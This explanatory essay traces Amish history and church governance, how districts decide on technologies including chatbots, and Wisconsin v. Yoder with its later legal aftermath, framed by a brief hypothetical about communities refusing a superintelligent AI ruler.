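# Religious exemptions for separatist communities: Wisconsin v. Yoder, the Amish and holdouts under superintelligent rule

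## The Amish, separation from the world and religious exemptions

A religious exemption is permission not to obey a law that binds everyone else. Courts and legislatures grant exemptions because obeying the law would burden a person's religion. Some of the most far-reaching requests come from separatist communities, which keep apart from mainstream schools, work, technology or politics to preserve their way of life. The best-known American example is the Old Order Amish, Anabaptist Christians who baptize only those old enough to choose and who limit technology and schooling. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted Amish parents from having to send their children to school after the eighth grade.

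Suppose an Amish couple wants their fourteen-year-old daughter to leave school and learn farm work at home. Both parents took a vow when they joined their church as adults, and they want the state to leave them alone. The daughter has taken no vow and probably won't for at least another four years. By then, the schooling she missed will have made it harder for her to take up some other ways of life.

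Adults in such a community can also have a stake in how much outsiders intervene. In *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country*, published on December 1, 2026, the Associated Press reported from Millersburg, Ohio, that Katie Troyer, an Amish woman, had stood before more than 100 fellow Amish and appealed to their leaders, as women urged those leaders to protect victims.

A superintelligent ruler would be an AI far more capable than humans that holds final governing authority. A holdout community would be a group that refuses to live under that ruler, or to accept its benefits, when most people have accepted its rule. The legal cases raise the question of whether the reasons for exempting the Amish would also support exempting a holdout community, including the children born into it.

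### Who the Old Order Amish are

The Amish descend from a movement of religious radicals that began in Europe in 1525. The radicals believed that a church should be voluntary and free of government oversight. Their opponents called them Anabaptists, meaning rebaptizers, because they baptized adults whom the Catholic or Protestant state churches had already baptized as infants. As many as 2,500 Anabaptists were executed in the movement's first century, according to the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. The killings strengthened the Anabaptists' belief that the true church would always be a minority, and gave them a lasting reason to keep their distance from governments and neighbors.

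In 1693 a group led by Jakob Ammann, an Anabaptist convert who lived in Switzerland and later in Alsace, broke away from other Anabaptists and became the Amish. Conservative Amish leaders in North America launched the Old Order movement with an agreement in 1865. They were at odds with progressives who had been organizing annual conferences since 1863. Raber, Sheets and Anderson (2019) translated the agreement in *Ordnungs Briefen of 1865, 1917, and 1939*.

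The Young Center estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years. Almost 60 percent live in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. Very few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from large families (five or more children on average) and from the 85 percent or more of children who join the church as young adults. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts every Amish group that travels by horse and buggy, including some, such as the New Order Amish, that are not Old Order in the strict sense. It leaves out car-driving groups such as the Beachy Amish.

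The Amish have no national governing body. Their main unit of organization is the church district, a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households, and there were 3,285 districts in 2026. A district typically has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, and it worships in its members' homes. Each district has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), the mostly unwritten rules that govern dress, conduct and technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the Ordnung bars Old Order members from owning cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, drawing electricity from public power lines, joining the military or initiating a divorce. It also bars them from attending high school or college, and this rule brought Amish parents into conflict with school-attendance laws.

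Beyond that common core, the rules vary widely between churches. According to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*, some churches prohibit indoor plumbing and even riding in vehicles, while in others the houses look like anyone else's inside and members get around by tractor. Generalizations about what the Amish believe therefore need some caution.

A person comes under the Ordnung by choosing baptism, a lifelong vow usually taken between the ages of 18 and 22 after several weeks of instruction. Someone who leaves before baptism faces no formal sanction, because the Amish regard membership as voluntary. A member who breaks the vow faces excommunication and shunning, as Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals* explains. The ministers first visit members and ask them to stop the behavior or give up the forbidden device, and the bishop may excommunicate only after repeated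 refusals. A person who returns and confesses usually regains membership after about six weeks, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* For those who stay out, the separation from family and friends can be devastating.

Rumspringa is the period in adolescence, before baptism, when parents stop controlling their children's weekends and the church does not yet have authority over them. Popular accounts focus on a wild version, with cars, bars and rented halls, which exists in some larger settlements and involves boys more than girls. Many young people play volleyball and sing hymns in one another's homes, and some Amish groups suppress Rumspringa.

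Sources differ on how much choice this gives young Amish people. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, told Quartz that they get to explore the outside world and so make "an informed decision" about it. Elizabethtown College's *Rumspringa* says the period reminds them that they have a choice, but that most of the forces in Amish life "funnel" them toward membership. The second view seems closer to the truth. A few years of free weekends, in a place where family, friends and work are all Amish, give young people little experience of the alternatives, and they have only an eighth-grade education to help them compare. Still, unlike churches that baptize infants, the Amish ask people for their consent as adults.

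### How a district decides on a technology

Outsiders often suppose that the Amish think machines are wicked. They readily buy gas grills and shop tools, and Amish mechanics build new equipment to fit their churches' rules. The worry, in the account that Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) gives, is that some devices would pull the community apart or speed its absorption into the society around it. Cars would let people live far from one another, and mass media would bring foreign values into the home. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why he didn't drive, the man answered, "Look what they did to your society," and then asked whether Wetmore knew the names of his own neighbors. (He did not.)

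A decision about a new technology usually starts with one person. In Wetmore's example, a man tires of his axe and begins using a chainsaw. No rule covers chainsaws, so he breaks none, though he may get some stern looks. Members of his district can then watch how the saw affects his work and his dealings with other people. They also watch neighboring districts that have allowed the device, and the non-Amish, who generally adopted it years before. "The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore says. An Amish business owner interviewed by WFDD, a North Carolina radio station, had a rule of thumb to be neither the first in the neighborhood to adopt a technology nor the last.

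Members formally review the Ordnung at a meeting about two weeks before each spring and fall communion service, and communion cannot go ahead until they agree on it. The bishop controls the agenda and can keep an issue off it, or can let a new device spread quietly while the district decides. He cannot decide alone, because every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, as Steven Nolt notes in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, and the burden of proof is on those who want change. Children and unbaptized teenagers have no vote, although the rules affect them as much as anyone else.

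Members ask how a new thing "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church," in the words of one minister whom Peaceful Societies quotes from Wetmore's research. Districts often let members use something without owning it, so a man may hire a driver but not keep a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric light but not wire her house. Districts are strictest about schools and homes, and looser about barns, workshops and distant building sites.

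Amish communities can also reverse their decisions. Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, put telephones in their houses in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the families collectively disconnected. They later built shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes so that they could make useful calls without having telephones in their homes.

Lindsay Ems came across a more recent compromise, the "black-box phone", during three years of fieldwork described in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls from the road. Several ministers wanted members to give up their cell phones, because private texting might lead to affairs and smartphones gave access to pornography. The black-box phone is an ordinary desk telephone wired to a box that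 connects to the cellular network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The ministers saw it as an advantage that the phone is awkward to carry, cannot send texts, and lets everyone in the van hear the conversation.

Districts can disagree about the same device. Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, has sold a computer with no internet connection to Amish and Mennonite businesses for about 20 years. He guesses that he sells 400 a year. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that buyers lined up for it at first and some communities then banned it.

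The process is less tidy than this account suggests. An Old Order man from Lancaster County, whose talk appears in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*, said that no authoritative council draws up lists of what to allow and forbid. Change "slides in" a little at a time, often by default. Individuals start it because they have to earn a living (land prices had put farms out of reach for many sons), and the church acts as a "governor or regulator" on the speed. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it. So the twice-yearly review is better understood as a way to slow change already under way than as a way to keep things out until a vote. It also depends on other people trying things first, since a district can learn from its neighbors' mistakes only if it has neighbors who are free to make them.

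### AI in Holmes County

Generative AI is now going through this process. The main account is Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, published on New York magazine's Intelligencer site in May 2026. German visited Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people in the country. The article opens with Daniel Wengerd, an Old Order minister whose wife noticed that he had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine to her. His congregation has ruled out smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access.

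Most of the chatbot use German found was mundane. Men who run businesses use chatbots to draft emails and contracts and to build spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Lewis Wengerd, 21, needed to research an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer to hand, so he called 1-800-ChatGPT on his flip phone. Maggie Harrison Dupré observes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that none of the people German spoke to uses a smartphone. Nearly all their digital life stays at work. John Wengerd, 19, saw a benefit in that: "I can't lay in bed for half an hour asking Chat stuff."

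New York Magazine oversells the trend in its headline and in the summary below it, which describes some sects as "all-in on ChatGPT". Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the internet, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000 people, that makes fewer than 2,000 users. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* makes a similar calculation but notes that it may miss teenagers, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than their parents can. The New York Magazine story also relies heavily on one extended family of early adopters.

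Lewis Wengerd's case shows how a new technology gets in. He reached the chatbot through a telephone that his church already allowed. Cell phones arrived in a similar way in the 1990s, as an extension of the business landline, and one Amish man described them to Nolt as "okay 2.0". Opinion hardened after 2007, when the phones began to carry the internet. Opinion on chatbots could harden too, once districts have seen for a few years how they affect families and work. In *Learning from the Amish*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2023) thinks the rest of society should follow the Amish example and make regulating technology about as central to ordinary politics as it is to Amish life.

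### What an exemption is and is not

The practices described so far need only toleration from the state, meaning that the government does not punish people for their religion. No American law requires anyone to own a television, for example, so a church can forbid televisions without an exemption. The Anabaptists of the sixteenth century did not have even toleration. An exemption becomes necessary when a law requires something that a religion forbids, or forbids something that it requires. It excuses believers from the law, which still applies to everyone else. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists three examples for the Amish: military service under a draft, school attendance until age sixteen, and the Social Security system.

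Some conflicts with general laws can be resolved without an exemption. When new milk-safety rules in the 1960s and 1970s required farmers to chill and stir their milk and deliver it daily, Amish methods did not comply. Some communities stopped selling milk and made cheese. Others built propane-powered refrigeration and arranged for the wholesaler to collect early on Saturday and again that night, so that Sunday stayed free. In other disputes, the two sides find no such arrangement. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) covers a dispute in Minnesota in which critics accused a county of criminalizing "being Amish". A rule that everyone must apply for permits electronically can be neutral as written and still be hardest on people whose church forbids computers.

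An exemption also differs from self-government, in which a group makes and enforces its own law in some area in place of the state's. The Ordnung resembles law, and members obey it closely, but it binds only those who accepted it at baptism, and exclusion is the worst penalty a district can impose. Ohio's criminal law applies in an Amish home as it does in any other home.

Secession would go furthest, since it takes people and territory out of the state's authority. The Amish do not ask for this. A family with a school exemption must still obey every other law and still has police protection. Because the family remains under the state's authority, the state can attach conditions to the exemption and later narrow or revoke it.

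The three Amish exemptions differ in whose life they affect. A man who refuses to fight is deciding for himself, based on a vow he took as an adult. The school exemption lets parents take their child out of school early, before the child has joined the church whose beliefs justify the exemption.

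## What Wisconsin v. Yoder decided and why

### School consolidation and the clashes in Iowa and Kansas

For a long time the Amish had little trouble with compulsory schooling. Rural children walked to a one-room school where many of the other pupils were Amish, and they finished at the eighth grade. Wisconsin required nothing more until 1933. Then states raised the leaving age, and districts replaced small schools with large consolidated ones. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Chief Justice Warren Burger traced the conflict to this change, because the new high schools were often far from home and "alien" to the way Amish children lived. Johnson-Weiner's *Old Order Amish Education* (2015) recounts that Amish parents had been fighting school authorities in several states since the 1920s.

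The most famous clash took place near Hazleton, Iowa, where Amish families ran two one-room schools. In 1961 the superintendent of the neighboring Oelwein district sought their votes for a merger by offering to lease their buildings, pay certified teachers and let them keep a curriculum that met Amish standards. The Amish voted as a bloc and decided a close election. The Oelwein school board then declared the arrangement temporary, according to Harrington's *Amish school crisis captured the world's attention in 1965*.

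By 1965 uncertified teachers were running the Amish schools, in violation of Iowa law. On November 19 officials came with a bus to take the children to the public school. Peaceful Societies reports that as the children walked toward the bus, someone shouted "run" in German, and they scrambled through a barbed-wire fence into a cornfield. Newspapers around the world printed a photograph of the scene. Public sympathy helped the Amish win exemptions from Iowa's school laws.

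The Kansas dispute was about schooling after eighth grade, as Yoder would be, while the Iowa families were fighting over grade schools and teachers' certificates. Kansas had let children leave school after eighth grade until its legislature removed the exception in 1965. LeRoy Garber's 15-year-old daughter, Sharon, was taking correspondence courses from a Chicago school and getting high grades. Her father also enrolled her in a new Amish school that met one morning a week. On other days, its pupils studied for an hour and worked at home for five hours.

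A judge fined Garber $5. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *State v. Garber* (1966), reasoning that religious liberty includes an absolute right to believe but only a limited right to act. It did not consider the length of a child's schooling a religious question. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case in a ruling of a few lines, *Garber v. Kansas* (1967). Kansas legislators created an exemption the next year anyway.

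### The prosecution in Green County

Old Order families began settling around New Glarus, in Green County, Wisconsin, in the mid-1960s. Walsh (2011), in *Supreme Court Lecture Recalls Amish School Case*, reports the historian Shawn Francis Peters's account of the dispute that followed. Jonas Yoder, a hog farmer, objected to a rule that his daughters change into gym uniforms and shower at school. In August 1968 the Amish opened their own grade schools. The district stood to lose about $20,000 in state aid, so the superintendent asked the parents to send the children back until the school census was over in mid-September. They refused, and the superintendent pressed county officials to charge three fathers. The charges concerned teenagers, although the district risked losing the aid because the younger children had left.

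Yoder and Wallace Miller were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy belonged to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15 and Vernon Yutzy was 14. All three had finished eighth grade in public school, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each, the lowest fine that the law allowed. (The maximum penalty was a $50 fine and three months in jail.)

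The fathers had not sought a test case. The National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom, a group of outsiders led by the Lutheran minister William Lindholm, had to persuade them to accept a lawyer, William Ball. Before the trial, Ball suggested a compromise already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers studied English, mathematics, health and social studies with an Amish teacher for three hours a week. The rest of the week they did farm and household work under their parents' supervision and kept a journal of it. Wisconsin's superintendent of public instruction refused because the plan would not give children a "substantially equivalent education".

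The fathers lost twice in the lower courts and then won in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Yoder* (1971). Five of the seven justices signed a cautious concurrence that left room to end the exemption if it came to threaten the school system. Justice Heffernan, the only dissenter, would have upheld the convictions, though he suspected that the prosecution's real purpose was to collect state aid, which he called "reprehensible". He pointed out that the law had never required a public or worldly school, so the Amish could run their own vocational school for children under 16. He wanted to suspend the sentences while they set one up. Ball had already proposed much the same arrangement and been refused, which weakens Heffernan's answer to the parents.

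The state appealed, and on May 15, 1972, the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers six to one, with two newly appointed justices taking no part. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy what they wanted.

### Burger's argument

The fathers relied on the Free Exercise Clause, the part of the First Amendment that bars laws prohibiting the free exercise of religion. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Court had applied it to a Seventh-day Adventist who lost unemployment benefits because she would not work on Saturdays. Burger drew from such cases the rule that only interests "of the highest order", and ones the state cannot serve in some other way, can outweigh a legitimate religious claim. His argument for the Amish runs as follows:

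1. The parents sincerely believe that sending their children to high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's.
2. This belief is part of a religion that governs almost everything the Amish do, so their way of life and their faith are inseparable.
3. Compulsory high school would gravely burden that religion and might destroy the communities that practice it.
4. The state has two important reasons for requiring school: to prepare capable citizens and to prepare adults who can support themselves.
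5. One or two more years of school would do little for either purpose in the case of Amish children, who already have eight years of school and then learn to work at home.

Wisconsin therefore had to show in some detail how exempting the Amish would damage its interests, and Burger found that it had not.

The state agreed that the parents were sincere and did not challenge the description of Amish belief. It argued that the First Amendment protects beliefs but not actions, the reasoning that had won in Kansas, and that the law treated everyone alike. Burger rejected both arguments. He reasoned that when a religion consists largely of rules about how to live, a court cannot protect the belief without protecting the conduct, and that a law that is neutral on its face can still burden one religion far more than others.

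The Amish accepted schooling through the eighth grade, but Burger reasoned that high school threatened their religion because of the children's age. Between 14 and 16, Amish teenagers learn the work of an Amish adult and prepare for the lifelong commitment of baptism. High school would take them away from home for much of that time and teach them to value competition and personal distinction. The parents also faced criminal punishment if they kept to their beliefs. Burger thought such a law would eventually force the Amish to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant.

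In weighing the state's interest, Burger agreed that education matters and asked what the last year or two of compulsory schooling would add. The Amish had supported themselves in America for more than 200 years. A former Green County sheriff testified that he knew of no Amish teenager arrested there, and the county's welfare director knew of no Amish person who was unemployed or on public assistance. Congress had exempted the Amish from Social Security taxes because of their self-sufficiency. Burger added that attendance laws were partly meant to keep children out of harmful jobs, a purpose that mattered much less on a family farm.

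The Court had held in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) that parents may choose a private school over a public one, but Burger said plainly that a state may make ordinary parents keep their children in some school until 16. The state needs a stronger justification only when parents combine their interest in a child's upbringing with a religious claim like that of the Amish.

The argument is weakest on children who later leave. Two more years of high school may well add little to an Amish farmer's life, but they could matter to someone who decides at 20 not to be one. Burger called the state's worry about such people "highly speculative". He saw no specific evidence of how many left, and he expected employers to want the skills and work habits of those who did. Neither side had good evidence. Burger resolved the doubt against the state, although the children would suffer if he was wrong.

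### The expert witnesses

Ball called two scholars at the trial. John Hostetler, an anthropologist at Temple University who had grown up Amish, testified that a modern high school could not pass on Amish values. He said compulsory attendance might do Amish children great psychological harm and would eventually destroy the Old Order church community in the United States. He also presented a study in which Amish eighth-graders did about as well as other children in basic skills. Donald Erickson, an education professor at the University of Chicago, called the Amish method of learning by doing an "ideal system" for preparing children to be Amish adults. He said the best evidence he could offer was the community's self-sufficiency.

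The prosecution established that the children were not in school and called no other witnesses, according to Lindholm, in *U.S. Supreme Court Case*, so the two professors' expert testimony went unanswered. Lindholm was hardly neutral, but Burger also describes the testimony as uncontradicted. Appeal courts work from the trial record, so the professors' opinions reached the Supreme Court more or less as established fact.

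Some of the ruling would stand without the expert testimony. The state had conceded that the parents were sincere, and no expert was needed to show that the law ordered them to do something their religion forbade. Hostetler's prediction made the case about a threat to a whole religion as well as a burden on three families. But Burger named no settlement that high school had destroyed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did mention Amish families who had sold their farms and left other states over school laws, including some who came to Wisconsin after facing daily fines in Iowa. That is evidence of a heavy burden, but not of a religion being destroyed, because the families moved to keep practicing it. Most of the New Glarus Amish moved away within a few years of winning the case. Walsh reports that one reason was a quarrel over whether they should have gone to court.

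The claim that Amish training was an adequate substitute for high school depends more on the experts' evidence, which was thin on this point. Hostetler's study tested eighth-graders, so it could not show what children learn at home between 14 and 16, the only years in dispute. Fischel (2012) re-examined the data in *Do Amish One-Room Schools Make the Grade?* According to Johnson-Weiner, he objected that the tests covered only subjects taught in Amish schools, which left out science, and that they were given only in certain areas and only in schools that agreed to take part.

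Erickson's praise was also limited, because he was judging how well the training prepared children for life inside the community. He had some connection to the defense, since the committee that organized it held its founding meeting at a conference he directed, according to Citizendium's *National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom*. That doesn't make him wrong, and Wisconsin could have found its own expert.

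Johnson-Weiner points out that the Amish were already varied in 1971, though Hostetler presented them as a uniform farming people who kept apart from the world and whose schools did as well as public ones. Some in northern Indiana were taking factory jobs, and church splits had produced groups as different as the very strict Swartzentruber Amish and the more liberal New Order. The communities whose pupils take standardized tests and do well on them tend to be the progressive ones. Swartzentruber schools teach little beyond reading, spelling, arithmetic and German, and the parents are not interested in how outsiders would grade them. The Swartzentruber Amish are probably the closest match to the farmers in Burger's opinion and have the most to fear from a worldly high school, but their schooling is the hardest to defend by the state's standards.

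Burger might have reached the same result without Erickson, given what the sheriff and the welfare director said. It is less clear that the exemption would have survived a competent expert for the state. Even on this one-sided record, one justice in the majority called the question close.

### How narrow the exemption was

Burger wrote that "probably few other religious groups or sects" could make the showing the Amish had made. Much of that showing was their history of about three centuries as a religious group, including two as a self-sufficient community in America. He contrasted them with people who claim to have recently discovered a "progressive" way of rearing children, and he reminded judges that they are not school boards.

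The Amish could also point to the vocational training that took the place of high school. Burger left states free to set reasonable standards for this training, as long as they did not interfere with the religion. Johnson-Weiner finds that officials seldom intervene and that many Amish communities have abandoned their formal vocational programs. Fewer families now have farm work to give a fourteen-year-old, and some parents start their children in school later so that they are older when they finish eighth grade.

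It also mattered that the parents wanted their children to miss two years of school at most, and that nobody had shown any harm to the children's physical or mental health or to public safety. Burger said that a state could override parents, even religious ones, if their decisions endangered a child's health or safety or threatened to create "significant social burdens". He left open what a court should do if a child wants to go to high school and the parents refuse. Frieda Yoder, the only one of the three children to testify, had said that she stayed away only because of her religion.

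### Thoreau and the objection of unequal treatment

Burger also ruled out people who reject modern society for secular reasons. His example was Henry David Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer who rejected the values of his time and went to live at Walden Pond. If the Amish objected to modern life for the same reasons as Thoreau, their claim would fail, because his choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious".

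Suppose two families on neighboring farms each take a daughter out of school at 14 and teach her the same work equally well. The girls are equally likely to support themselves. One family is following the biblical instruction not to conform to the world. The other has concluded, after long thought, that industrial society ruins people. Under Burger's reasoning, the state may fine only the second family, because its objection isn't religious.

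Justice Douglas thought the Court had already rejected this distinction in its military draft cases. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), it interpreted an exemption for religious objectors to cover any sincere belief that fills the place in a person's life that God fills for a believer. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it exempted a man who objected to war because he valued human life in itself, and partly because of his view of world politics. Douglas saw no acceptable alternative to this broad idea of religion in a country with so many faiths.

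The draft cases don't settle the matter, because in them the justices were interpreting an act of Congress. The First Amendment protects the exercise of religion by name and does not mention philosophy. Burger also worried that ordered liberty cannot survive if every person may "make his own standards" on matters where society has important interests. He denied that an exemption favors religion, which might have violated the Establishment Clause, the First Amendment's bar on government establishing a religion. In his view, the exemption only removed a heavy obstacle that the school law had put in the way of the Amish, a religious society much older than the law, and gave them no state support.

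The point about removing an obstacle answers a neighbor who is happy to send her children to high school, but not a secular parent who objects as strongly as the Amish do, because the law burdens him too. The practical worry doesn't justify the line between religious and secular objectors either. A secular community with several generations behind it, its own training and a good record would be about as easy to identify as the Amish, and a solitary believer with a private revelation would be as hard to check as Thoreau. Thoreau makes the line look reasonable because he went to the pond alone.

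A fairer test would separate preferences from convictions that people feel bound to obey whatever the consequences. It would class most dislike of modern life as preference, along with some religious habits. A few secular objectors, like Welsh, would pass. Burger's distinction is defensible as a reading of the constitutional text but hard to defend as equal treatment.

Douglas also objected that the majority was rewarding a religion it admired. Burger had compared the Amish to the monks who preserved Western learning in the Middle Ages and to Thomas Jefferson's "sturdy yeoman". Douglas answered that a religion counts as a religion whatever its members' criminal records, and said he wasn't sure how his fellow Presbyterians would fare if judged by theirs. As Heffernan had, he quoted passages on drinking and suicide among the Amish from Hostetler's own book.

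Some of Burger's praise was relevant, because Wisconsin had argued that children without high school might become a burden on society, and the Amish record of obeying the law and staying off welfare is evidence against that. His references to monks and yeomen were not relevant. The demand for a long history is more troubling, because no new religion can meet it. A sect that began ten years ago can't show how three generations of its children turned out, however sincere the parents are.

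### The case Justice White would have decided the other way

Justice Byron White joined Burger's opinion but also wrote a concurrence, joined by Justices William Brennan and Potter Stewart, that gave more weight to the state's side. He wrote that some Amish children may want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers or historians, and will need formal training to do so. He thought a state could legitimately try to give them "an option other than the life they have led". He also pointed to evidence that many leave the faith when they come of age, including Hostetler's trial testimony that the church had lost members. Burger had found no specific evidence of such losses.

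White sided with the parents because their departure from the law was "relatively slight". Eight years of school had given the children basic literacy, and Wisconsin had not shown that stopping there would keep them from learning academic skills later. He wrote that it would have been "a very different case for me" if the religion had forbidden all schooling and any compliance with the state's educational standards.

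White's limits matter because seven justices took part, and Burger would have had only three votes without White, Brennan and Stewart. All three signed the majority opinion, so it stands as the opinion of the Court. Still, nothing suggests that a majority supported exempting parents who kept their children out of school altogether.

White did not discuss the cases in between, such as a group that teaches its children to read and then stops at the fourth grade. His reasons for exempting the Amish all get weaker as the years of schooling fall, so he would probably have ruled against parents who allowed some schooling but much less than the Amish did.

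## How far the Yoder exemption reaches today

An Amish family in the Yoders' position would almost certainly win again today. For everyone else, the Supreme Court cut back religious exemptions in 1990, leaving Yoder as an unusual exception, and then in 2025 turned Yoder into a general rule for religious parents. Amish parents in New York are now trying to use that rule against a law that keeps unvaccinated children out of school, but so far they have lost.

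### Employment Division v. Smith

A drug rehabilitation organization in Oregon fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony. Peyote was illegal in Oregon, and the state refused them unemployment benefits. Under the approach Burger had used in Yoder, Oregon would have needed a reason of the highest order. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court dropped that requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that believers must obey a neutral and generally applicable law even when it forbids something their religion requires. Such a law does not target religion or favor comparable secular conduct. Scalia borrowed the rule's wording from a concurring opinion in *United States v. Lee* (1982), a tax case that an Amish employer had lost.

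The older approach was a form of strict scrutiny, under which a law stands only if it is narrowly tailored to serve an interest of the highest order. Scalia thought applying this test to every law that burdens somebody's religion would be "courting anarchy", because people could then claim exemptions from almost any civic duty, including compulsory vaccination.

He did not overrule Yoder. He explained it as a "hybrid" case, in which the parents had combined their religious claim with a separate constitutional right to direct their children's education. It is hard to see why two claims that would each fail alone should succeed together, and many judges gave the idea little weight. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has declined to apply stricter review to hybrid claims. Several other appeals courts read Yoder as limited to its facts, as the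 Second Circuit recounted in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). For about 35 years, then, Yoder protected the Amish but gave other religious parents very little protection.

Congress responded to *Smith* by passing the Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 1993. The act restored strict scrutiny for any government action that substantially burdens religion, including action under a general law. Four years later, in *City of Boerne v. Flores*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not impose this on the states, so the act now applies only to the federal government. More than half the states have passed similar laws. New York has not, which is why the Amish parents there had to rely on the Constitution.

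### Mahmoud v. Taylor and its dissent

The school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its reading lessons for children from prekindergarten to fifth grade. It initially let parents take their children out of those lessons, but later stopped. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued, and in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with them 6–3.

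Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion in Mahmoud v. Taylor (2025) relied heavily on Yoder and rejected the view that it was a special rule for the Amish. When a law imposes a burden "of the same character" as the one in Yoder, strict scrutiny applies even if the law is neutral and generally applicable. A burden has that character when it substantially interferes with a child's religious development and poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs and practices the parents want to pass on. The school board argued that it could not manage so many requests to excuse children from the lessons, but Alito was unpersuaded because the board still let children leave other lessons.

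The Maryland parents in Mahmoud lived in the suburbs of Washington and wanted to keep using the public schools. They would not have persuaded Burger, because they had no separate way of life to show a court, but the Court ruled for them without requiring one.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She did not think that hearing a story read aloud burdens anyone's religion. The Court's earlier cases had looked for coercion, in which the government makes people act against their faith or penalizes them for following it. Yoder fit that description because Wisconsin prosecuted fathers for keeping their children out of a setting their religion told them to avoid altogether. The Maryland children did not have to affirm anything, and their parents could still teach them otherwise at home.

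Sotomayor also doubted that schools could operate under the new rule. Biology, history and ordinary novels all expose children to ideas their parents reject, and a school cannot easily predict which page will offend which family. Sending notices and supervising the children who leave takes staff and money. She expected some schools to drop contested books to avoid the trouble, which would let a few parents decide what everyone else's children read.

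Her argument about exposure is less convincing on the facts of the case than in general. Alito stressed how young the children were, and the board had given teachers suggested answers for pupils who questioned the books' message, which went somewhat beyond exposure. But her worry about limits was sound. Whether there is a "very real threat of undermining" a belief is a matter of judgment, and Alito did not explain how a court should recognize such a threat outside a classroom. Parents soon brought cases about vaccines that depended on that question.

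### The questions a court now asks

A judge who hears a claim for a religious exemption from a state law now works through roughly these questions:

1. Does the law burden a sincere religious belief? Courts rarely doubt sincerity.
2. Is the law neutral? It is not if officials acted out of hostility to religion, or restricted a practice because it was religious.
3. Is the law generally applicable? It is not if it treats comparable secular conduct better than religious conduct (a rule from *Tandon v. Newsom*, 2021), or if it lets officials decide case by case whose reasons deserve an exemption (*Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, 2021).
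4. Even if the law is neutral and generally applicable, does it burden a child's religious upbringing in the way that Wisconsin's law did in Yoder?
5. Which test follows? Strict scrutiny applies if the law is not neutral, is not generally applicable, or imposes a burden like Yoder's. Otherwise the state needs only a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it. Nearly every law passes that second test, which lawyers call rational basis review.

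Parents whose claims receive strict scrutiny can still lose. A group that ends its children's schooling at the fourth grade could probably show the kind of religious burden that triggers strict scrutiny. The state would then point out that it has a far stronger interest in adults who can read well than in two more years of high school.

### New York's vaccination law and the Amish schools

Starting in 1966, New York let parents with sincere religious objections send unvaccinated children to school. In 2018 and 2019, the United States had its worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years, with New York at the center. *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the disease spread among the state's Orthodox Jewish communities and that nobody died. City health officials traced 44 cases to a single child with a religious exemption. Legislators also had figures showing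 that at least 170 schools in the state had vaccination rates below 70 percent, compared with a goal of 95 percent. In June 2019 they repealed the religious exemption and kept the medical one.

Some Amish schools kept admitting unvaccinated children. The state's health department audited three of them in late 2021, and the health commissioner later fined them a total of $118,000. The law allows a fine of up to $2,000 per child per day. The department counted each child for only one day at two of the schools, which came to $52,000 for 26 children and $46,000 for 23. The third, Shady Lane School, had supplied no records, so the department assumed it had one unvaccinated child for ten days and asked for $20,000. The fines were conservative by that calculation, as the commissioner said, but they were ruinous for three small country schools, which said that further penalties would close them.

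To comply with the law, the parents could vaccinate their children, which they believed their faith forbade, or teach them at home. They rejected home teaching because they considered learning in a group "a vital part" of a child's spiritual development. Cory Anderson, a Penn State expert on Amish health who is himself Amish, told Curtis that Amish "positions vary" on vaccination, though it is generally rare among the Amish in New York.

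The parents and schools sued in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case, and the Second Circuit agreed in March 2025. On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court threw out the Second Circuit's judgment and ordered it to reconsider the case in light of Mahmoud. Lawyers call such an order a GVR, short for "grant, vacate, remand." The justices gave no reasons. On June 30, 2026, the same three appeals judges ruled for New York again.

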